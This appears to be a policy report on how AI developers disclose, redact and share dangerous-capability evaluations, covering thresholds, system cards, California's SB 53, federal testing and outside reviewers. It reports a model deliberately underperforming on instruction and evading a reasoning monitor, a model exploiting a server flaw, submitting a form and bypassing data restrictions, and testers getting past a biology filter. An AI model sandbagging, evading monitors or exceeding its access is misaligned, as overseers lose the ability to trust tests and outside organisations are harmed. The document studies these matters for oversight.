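> We attach the 200 questions with their answers, and the prompts that raised the score from 33% to 41%. The model did best on one topic, answering 12 of 14 questions correctly, and we attach those answers too.

The version with figures lets a reader redo the reasoning, which nobody could do from the shortest version. For a score of 41% on 200 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 34% to 48%, just below the line. If the test had only 50 questions, the same score would have an interval of 27% to 55%, and the developer could not have ruled anything out under its own rule, yet the shortest version would read the same.

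Only the complete version could help an attacker, and most of what it adds doesn't affect the check. The exception is the topic on which the model got 12 of 14 right. An average can hide a narrow strength, and a beginner stuck on that topic would get good help from this model. Readers of the version with figures can therefore check that the developer followed its rule, but not whether the rule should have been based on an average. The developer could say publicly that the model did much better on one unnamed topic, and ask an outside expert who has seen the answers to state whether it matters.

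### Hidden thresholds

Safety frameworks usually define their thresholds in public, in words, and developers then attach numbers to particular tests. In its July 2026 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numbers tied to levels of risk. Some developers prefer to keep their numbers private, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

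One worry is that publishing a threshold together with a score shows attackers when a model has become useful to them. But developers generally announce when they start treating a model as dangerous, so the number adds little. Another worry is that, because the science is immature, a company that publishes a number may feel bound by it when other evidence points elsewhere. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may need to weigh all the evidence together, and recommend publishing in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the company could later revise. This answers the second worry quite well, because the company can publish numbers without being bound by them.

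A newer argument for withholding a test's threshold is that a model could learn it from training data and deliberately score below it, for example getting 45% when the threshold is 50%. In a related experiment described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was following instructions, so the results are evidence of ability, not of any wish to deceive. They are still a reason to keep a threshold out of training data or publish it only after the test, but not to withhold it permanently.

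Sometimes the developer has no choice. When it runs nuclear tests with the US government, for example, the details may be secret by law.

The main problem with a hidden threshold is that outsiders can't enforce it. Suppose the invented model had scored 52%, and the developer had then quietly moved its threshold from 50% to 60%. The public would still read "below our threshold". A regulator, customer or journalist can show that a company broke its rule only if they know the rule. Even an honest company may let its threshold drift, because the people who set it are often under pressure to release the model.

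A public threshold doesn't bind a company, but it makes changes visible. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, outsiders could compare the two wordings and argue about them because the old one had been published.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the developer registers its threshold with a credible outside body before testing, then explains in its report what would have changed the conclusion. In their example, the developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise the risk level if the model meets any three of five conditions, such as improving novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The developer can still change its mind later, as long as it admits doing so. If it is worried about the next model reading the threshold, it could change the questions before the next test.

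### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within three days of each other. Each company tested whether its model could help a novice make a known biological weapon and decided, as a precaution, to act as though it could.

| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of help to novices | Three automated tests, plus trials with experts and non-experts | Four tests, plus outside testing and earlier laboratory studies |
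| Results against the company's own lines | Above the line on two of the three | Above the line on three of the four |
| How the company dealt with refusals | For several scores, tested an earlier version with the safeguards removed | Counted refusals as correct answers |
| Tests the company may drop | One of the three | Two of the four |

The two companies' treatment of refusals distorts their scores differently. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, so its scores are an upper limit on what the model can do. It explained that some large jumps in Astra's scores came mostly from training the model to refuse more. Without that explanation, readers would have thought that Astra's knowledge of biology had improved sharply. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos without safeguards, but it still occasionally refused or underperformed, so its scores may be a little low. Readers therefore can't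 directly compare the two companies' scores, even on the same test.

Anthropic gave the threshold and the score for each test. On VCT the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic had recently updated how it runs VCT, and it published earlier models' scores under both methods. The older Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 under the new method but lost by 0.56 to 0.59 under the old one, so readers can see that a gap of a few hundredths doesn't reliably show which model is better. But Anthropic included no sample question in its biological results, and it referred readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of the automated tests. McCaslin and colleagues would mark the report down for that, because they count only what is in the report.

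The companies also tested whether their models could help with novel weapons, a more serious danger. OpenAI is replacing two of its three older tests with three new ones. It reported that no result in the new set of four crossed its line, and it published the retired tests' results one last time so readers can look for signs that the switch mattered. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exceeded the line on a test of designing RNA sequences, set at the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, and on a test of predicting how virus shells assemble. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the danger threshold, because experts who worked with it found that it had few original ideas and poor judgement.

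Anthropic published the scale that those experts used, which runs from 0 for nothing beyond a simple web search to 4 for insights comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. One chemist gave a 0, although two others thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. These figures show how much the experts disagreed without revealing anything hazardous. But Anthropic didn't say what ratings would have led it to the opposite conclusion, so outsiders can't test the judgement behind its decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also noted the dependence on tests that need a lot of human work. Anthropic had already called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

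According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, the company publishes full results in separate safety reports and a summary in each model card. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level as a warning. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. Outsiders can learn from such an announcement that a model is getting close to the critical level, even if they don't know the number for either threshold.

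An outside body can get around the differences between companies by running the same test on everyone's models. SecureBio does this, and its public dashboard covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures. It can publish scores without publishing questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. An attacker learns from this that about a third of the high-risk requests got through, but not which ones.

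## Redacting a report and stating the reasons

A reporting standard can specify which facts about a test a developer should publish, but someone still has to cut the full draft down to a public version. How they make the cuts affects whether readers notice them and whether anyone can check them later.

### From the full draft to the public version

It is safest to write the complete report first and cut afterwards. An author who writes straight for publication leaves out sensitive details while drafting, so colleagues can't review those omissions. The people who decide whether to release the model should also work from the complete draft, not the public version.

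The drafters then mark the passages that may need redacting, keeping each as short as possible, and give a reason for each. One reason per passage is best because each kind of reason has its own test. A safety redaction depends on what an attacker would gain from the passage, and a trade-secret redaction on what a competitor would gain. The reasons also expire at different times. A company may be able to describe a weakness in a filter a few months after fixing it, but the name of a pathogen could stay hazardous for decades. If two reasons seem to apply, the drafters can often split the passage. If they can't, they should choose the reason that would justify the redaction by itself as the main one and mention the other.

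Before removing a passage, the drafters should try to rewrite it. Suppose that an invented developer's full draft reads:

> Testers got past our biology filter in 9 of 200 attempts. [Two sentences describe the method.] We fixed the weakness in May, and the same testers then failed in all 200 new attempts. The repaired filter uses 4% of the computing power needed for each request.

A careless editor would replace all of this with "[Redacted for safety and commercial reasons]". A careful one might publish:

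> Testers got past our biology filter in 9 of 200 attempts. [Cut 1: two sentences on the method. Attackers could try it on other companies' models.] We repaired the weakness in May, and the same testers then failed in 200 attempts out of 200. [Cut 2: one sentence on running costs. Trade secret.]

A reader of the careful version can calculate that the filter let through 4.5% of attempts before the repair. If the true rate afterwards were 1.5%, the testers would have had only about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row (0.985²⁰⁰), so the rate is probably lower than that, provided that the new attempts were as inventive as the old ones. The developer may not need the second cut, because it could write that the filter uses less than a tenth of the computing power, which shows that the filter is affordable and gives a rival very little information.

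After a report is redacted, someone outside the drafting team should argue against the cuts. The drafters know what was removed, so they can't easily tell how the public version reads to someone who doesn't. A simple check is to give that version to a colleague who hasn't seen the full one, ask how large the risk seems, and compare the answer with the report's own conclusion. If the two differ, the cuts have changed what the report means. Whoever argues against the cuts needs enough time and authority to get a passage restored, which is hard once the company has set a publication date.

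The public version also needs a redaction statement. METR published a fairly thorough one with its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and quoted the company's reason. METR also acknowledged that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing their content, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

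A statement about redactions is useful even if the developer removed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but had made no redactions. Without that disclosure, readers who knew about the veto would have had to guess whether anything had been removed.

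The developer should keep the unredacted report and a list of the cuts, with the reason for each cut, any objections to it, and a date for reviewing it. California law now requires developers to keep at least some of this.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to law firm ZwillGen's guide *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The law requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a short transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

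California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer that redacts must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", but a developer can nearly always reveal whether it removed a laboratory method or a business figure, so blacking out text without explanation would seldom be enough.

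The clause, however, applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with that part of the act. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the document might serve some regulatory requirements and that it would meet any others through separate documents. A redaction in a system card that doubles as a transparency report clearly has to satisfy SB 53, but it isn't obvious that a redaction in a risk report does.

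The act also requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that publishes a full assessment with one paragraph blacked out has to explain the redaction, but a developer that publishes a summary omitting the same material does not. The duty to explain therefore falls most heavily on the companies that publish the most detail. The act does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should rule out the worst summaries, but an accurate summary can still leave out what an expert would most want to know.

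The act also does not require a developer to reconsider a redaction. A company could lawfully keep a passage secret for five years and then delete it, even if the reason for secrecy disappeared after six months.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety protocols and give state officials the unredacted version on request, according to ZwillGen. California's redaction clause requires developers to keep the full text but not to show it to anyone. New York's version was the stronger check because officials who could see the redacted passages could judge whether the redactions were necessary. The governor later signed an amended act, so the 2025 wording shows what the legislature first wanted but can't be relied on as the law in force.

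The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers publish a summary. A summary is easier to read than pages of blacked-out text but, like California's summaries, it doesn't show readers where material was left out.

### Anthropic's redaction policy

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must address, and redaction isn't one of them. A company can therefore comply without publishing rules for what it redacts. Anthropic does publish some, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026. The policy commits the company to keeping redactions in its risk reports to a minimum, and lists grounds for redaction that overlap with California's but are broader.

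| Ground for a cut | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes, and other confidential business information |
| Public safety | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's cybersecurity | Yes | Not listed separately |
| National security | Yes | Yes, as a legal restriction |
| Legal duties | Federal or state law | Legal obligations, including contracts |
| Personal privacy | Not listed | Yes |
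| Anything else | No | Possibly, since the list is open-ended |

Including contracts lets a developer create its own ground for redaction by promising a business partner secrecy. SB 53 has no such ground, so to redact a passage from a document the act covers, the developer would have to show that the passage was also a trade secret or fell under another item on California's list.

Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public risk report. The company only "aims" to give a brief justification, and it warns that this will often be very general. The July version of the policy introduced the disclosure requirement, although Anthropic noted that its previous report already met it.

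The same update reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That concern is reasonable, but the policy relies on employees who have read everything to object if the public version misleads, and fewer employees are now guaranteed access to the full report.

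Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) can each decide that a report meets this definition.

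That definition is good because it depends on what readers can do with the remaining text, not on how many words are missing. A report could fail because one number was removed, even if another passed with 30 pages on model security removed.

The rule's weaker point is that both conditions must hold, so a heavily redacted report on biological weapons would not require outside review if no model had crossed the research threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, called "highly capable" a very high bar when Anthropic introduced the rule in February 2026. By November, METR thought it plausible that the models in the August report had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and it redacts much of the evidence about how far AI has sped up its research. Since April 2026 the Trust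 has also been able to request an outside review of any report, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so for the August one.

### How cuts go wrong

An early Anthropic report shows the problem with giving a single explanation for redactions made for different reasons. The opening of the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) explained that the company had removed text either because it would directly increase the risk of misuse or because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Both reasons are legitimate, but this explanation covered every redaction, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to a given one or judge whether the company had been too cautious. Anthropic did ask METR and an internal review team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, which gave both a chance to distinguish the two kinds.

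A single stated reason can still leave the motive unclear. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment because the information could speed up rivals. That concern could be commercial, protective or both. Anthropic could have been clearer by saying which motive would have justified the redactions by itself.

A cut is more misleading when it removes a figure but leaves the conclusion that rested on it. For example, Anthropic stated in August 2026 that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version contained a central estimate of the speed-up, just below two, and a caveat that the true figure might be above two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been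 more informative than "less than two".

The missing text would have helped Anthropic as well as its critics, because it included a reason to think the estimate was too high. It's also hard to see what secret the omission protected, since "Our central estimate is just under two, and we can't rule out a figure above two" reveals nothing about how the company does its research. If Anthropic thought the number was sensitive, it could have put a marker after the conclusion showing that a figure was missing. Readers would then have known there was an estimate and could have asked how close it was.

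Developers also remove whole passages when they could have removed a few details. In its review of the August draft, Claude criticized Anthropic for redacting one incident in full. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the other two criticisms in more detail. Criticism that comes so late can improve only the next report.

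Two months later Anthropic showed that it could describe incidents without exposing the people involved. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It said this was to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked. Some were US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each one and briefed the White House. Readers still learn what the model did, which is most of what they need to judge its behaviour. These incidents were less serious than some others Anthropic has reported, and the one in the August report may have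 been harder to disguise, but the same method applies.

### What an unjustified cut can cost

SB 53 has no specific penalty for excessive redaction. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework. An unnecessary redaction, or one without the required description, would probably make a document non-compliant, although this isn't explicit in the act. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

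The penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single violation can cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, records that lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison with New York's bill written before that state's governor had signed it, reports that New York's 2025 text would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

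The good-faith exception would make some cases very hard to win. If the attorney general sued over a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2", the company could reply that its central estimate really was below two. But as the act is worded, the exception covers only misleading statements, so a company couldn't use it to defend an unnecessary or unexplained redaction.

Detecting improper redactions is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the fine. The attorney general can't tell whether a blacked-out passage was a trade secret, and California's redaction clause doesn't require the developer to send anyone the original. An employee could report an improper redaction, and SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the act, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed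 contractors from the protection. Some of the 200 or more people who read Anthropic's full reports may not be covered.

Anthropic's policy adds an outside review roughly once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right. The reviewer could find that Anthropic had failed to disclose a redaction, but would have no authority to decide that a disclosed redaction was excessive.

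ZwillGen nevertheless advises companies not to redact so much that their disclosures stop being useful, and to have lawyers decide which parts of their protocols and test results are safe to withhold. If a case did reach court, the text the developer had kept for five years would be the main evidence. The developer could also produce its reasons if it had recorded a specific one for each cut at the time, but would have to reconstruct them years later if it had written only "safety and commercial reasons" for the whole report.

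## Giving governments the fuller version

A developer can satisfy California's redaction clause by keeping the full text in its own files. But governments do receive some material that the public never sees, because a law requires it or developers offer it. Europe gets something close to the whole report, California gets a summary, and the US federal government can test the model itself.

### Who receives what

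Four public bodies are among the main recipients of the fuller versions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, a state law.

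| Recipient | Must developers share? | What protects the material | Who else may receive it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | No, officially | Nondisclosure and security terms | Unclear, because the government has not published its framework | Very little |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Terms agreed with each developer | Depends on those terms | Selected results, sometimes without the model's name |
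| EU AI Office | Yes | A duty of confidentiality in the AI Act | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU | In some cases, a summary by the developer |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Access only for staff who need it, and an exemption from the public records law | For incident reports, the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government | Yearly anonymous figures on incidents, starting in 2027 |

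The AI Office has the broadest right to see documents. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice agreed to send it their safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the EU market, a report on the model's risks. They may redact these only where their own country's national security law requires it. Most frontier developers are American, so the AI Office's copies can lack classified US test results. Signatories have to publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce a serious risk. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it. The European Commission can demand documents from any developer and fine those that withhold them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

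The British institute has no legal power to demand anything. Several companies promised in 2023 to give it early or priority access to their models, but it depends on their goodwill for access to future ones, which gives it a reason to be tactful in public. In May 2024 it reported that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but it identified the five models it tested only by colours. Policymakers could learn from the report how fast the technology was moving, but customers could not use it to choose between companies.

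California's SB 53 requires large developers that must publish a safety framework to also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because a company may use its strongest model in its own research for months before publishing a system card. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The office may share incident reports after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law doesn't list the internal-use summaries among the documents the office may share, and the yearly public report covers only incidents.

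The confidential filing is also only a summary, and SB 53 gives the office no clear power to demand the assessment behind it. An official who reads "we consider the risk from internal use to be low" in a confidential filing can hardly check the claim any better than someone who reads the same sentence in a system card.

### The federal arrangement in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first build a classified test of how capable models are in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to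 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order requires appropriate terms on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. But it offers the government access only to the model and not to the developer's evidence about it, so officials could run their own tests for a month without seeing an unredacted risk report. The order also defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at biology and mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The threshold comes from a classified process, so outsiders can't tell why one model qualifies and another doesn't.

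The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only among the bodies that the others must consult. CAISI's access comes from separate voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make vetting compulsory but could build a voluntary system from tools that CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency already had.

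The order's text supports their view, since it rules out any reading that would authorize a licensing requirement. On June 5, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order set up the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. A week later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

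In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In an earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has just watched the government take a rival's product off the market is unlikely to refuse a request. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, but a developer may comply without being sure that refusing is dangerous.

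The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the British institute, which can't read the framework but could lose early access to most of the strongest models because of it.

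The reasons for withholding a dangerous test question don't apply to the rules on who must submit a model and what happens next, because those rules would be of very little use to an attacker.

### Nuclear weapons tests

When an AI model is tested for knowledge of nuclear weapons, the US government knows more about the subject than the developer does. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies information about how to design and manufacture nuclear weapons as Restricted Data. The government has long treated such information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out, until an official declassifies it. A developer therefore can't easily write and grade its own test. Questions good enough to measure real danger would probably contain Restricted Data, and most of the company's staff could not lawfully see the answers.

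A government agency can also do the testing itself. Anthropic began a formal partnership in February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic explained that NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and that the company did not publish the results. Even Anthropic's staff may therefore not have known which answers worried the testers. The public learned that the tests took place and that they influenced the model's safeguards.

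The two organisations did find a way to use some of the secret knowledge. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list's level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier had correctly sorted about 96% of test conversations. Anthropic had generated those conversations artificially, so the classifier may do worse with real users.

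Secrecy law also limits what a developer can promise, because only the government can release Restricted Data. Outside reviewers without a security clearance can't check the result. Biology has no equivalent category, which is partly why US officials could only advise the journals about the H5N1 papers.

### The argument for tiered disclosure

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different readers different amounts of information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and the co-authors came from there, universities and think tanks. Governments would receive nearly everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs, the computing power used for them and how the company chose its training data. Other developers and independent experts would receive safety test results, reports of incidents and near misses,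 and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own.

The main argument is that governments can act on detail that the public can't use. An official who learns that a model has a new biological ability can ask specialists to run further tests or prepare defences. In one example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

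Kolt and colleagues decide who receives information mainly by how commercially sensitive it is. In their biological examples, only governments receive the list of training data, while governments, rival developers and outside experts all receive the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. A company following this scheme could send its most hazardous findings to a dozen organisations while restricting a fairly harmless list of datasets to governments. Kolt and colleagues do require experts to have excellent security, and suggest sending some findings to only part of a government. The Frontier Model Forum's later tiers depend more on danger, and reserve specific weaknesses for the few people who have to act on them.

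The scheme has no tier for the public. It is a good reason for companies to tell governments more than they publish, but it doesn't justify publishing less on the grounds that officials have seen the rest.

They also don't specify whether a developer should report on fixed dates or when a model reaches some level of ability. The later rules differ on this. The federal order counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never trigger the requirement. California's quarterly filings cover internal use but contain much less detail.

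### Whether governments can use what they receive

Kolt and colleagues think a government body must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal power to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. It's hard to find a recipient that meets all four conditions. The NSA is very good at keeping secrets and understands hacking, but it answers to the president. The British institute has the scientists but lacks the legal power. The AI Office has the power, though most of the models it must judge are made on another continent. California's emergency office has a legal right to developers' summaries, but it has no long record of judging AI research, and SB 53 doesn't let it stop a model.

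Staffing limits all of these arrangements. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, it would have to delay models or approve them after a quick review, which the public could not easily tell from a thorough one.

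Confidentiality can also hide inaction. If an agency reads evidence of a serious risk and does nothing, the developer can still truthfully announce that it informed the government, and the public will probably find this reassuring. Agencies could partly remedy this, without revealing anything hazardous, by publishing how many confidential reports they received, how many they questioned and how many led to a change. SB 53's yearly report on incidents comes closest to this, but it need not cover what the office did with the internal-use summaries.

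Hackers can also steal what developers send to governments. In 2023 hackers based in China read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. A developer that sends four governments a full account of how to defeat its biology filter creates four more places to steal it from. The risk is smaller if the developer gives officials access instead of documents. They can read the most dangerous passages on the developer's premises, or test the model on the developer's computers, and take away only their conclusions.

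The government may also use what it learns to favour or punish a company. The Trump administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over a separate Pentagon dispute. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted towards "taking down Anthropic". Others worry about favouritism. An article in Just Security warns that an ambitious reading of the order would let the White House and a small set of developers control the market together. Conner imagines a president secretly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other.

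There is no public proof that officials used confidential safety information against Anthropic, but the sequence of events could still discourage companies from being frank. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. Conner traces the June order to that announcement, and ten days after the order the government restricted the model's successor. Lawyers at a rival company might well advise it to tell officials less. Kolt and colleagues foresaw a milder form of this problem, in which a duty to disclose test results discourages companies from testing rigorously. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that a company's report can't increase its legal liability. This would help against lawsuits but not against export controls. Hiding the company's name wouldn't help either, since Kolt and colleagues want trustworthy governments to know who filed each report.

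Courts and legislatures could do more to reduce the risk. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn it. An agency that has to give a judge its reasons would find it harder to disguise a grudge as a safety finding, even if the judge had to read some of the evidence in private.

### What three bills would give evaluators

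Members of Congress have proposed replacing the voluntary arrangement with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing, and therefore in who sees information withheld from the public.

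The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external use. An evaluator working there is much better placed to notice omissions from a risk report than an official who receives the finished report. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on growth, officials would need the kind of evidence about research speed that Anthropic has redacted from public documents.

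Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing the administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent verification organisations would do the testing, so how much the government learned would depend on what those organisations had to give it. If a regulator received only a pass or fail result, it would know little more than the public.

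A private tester may want the developer's business next year, while a government tester works for an administration that may have its own quarrel with the company. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. It would be more independent of the companies, but the events of June 2026 are a reason to doubt that it would be equally independent of the White House, unless the law also protected the evaluators from political instructions.

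According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the earlier FRONTIER Act would have replaced a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's confidential filings would probably continue alongside any federal system. This matters partly because, although the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, the White House is relying on a pact that Duball reported in September in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

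## Having an outside reviewer check what was withheld

Officials who read a confidential safety report seldom tell the public what they thought of it. A trusted intermediary, an outside body that sees the withheld material, can report publicly on it instead. METR has taken this role several times. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all concerning Anthropic.

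### The terms to settle first

A reviewer who reads only the unredacted report can compare it with the public version and judge the cuts, but can't tell whether the full report left something out. To find omissions, the reviewer needs the evidence behind the report and time with the staff who produced it. The reviewer and the company should agree in advance whether the company may refuse a request.

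The review will probably contain confidential details, so the company will want to redact it too. A sensible agreement lets the company remove facts but not the reviewer's opinions. Even this limited right could still let the company remove much of the review, because nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company is non-public. METR has therefore secured the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Without these disclosures, readers could not tell a review that had lost its main evidence from one with no redactions.

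A company that can veto an outside review has more power than one that can only redact it, because a veto can keep the public from learning that the review exists. Anthropic had a veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' review of one part of its August 2026 report but didn't use it.

METR runs on donations and can't accept any from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Developers do give it free access to their models, which is valuable, but it could survive without their money.

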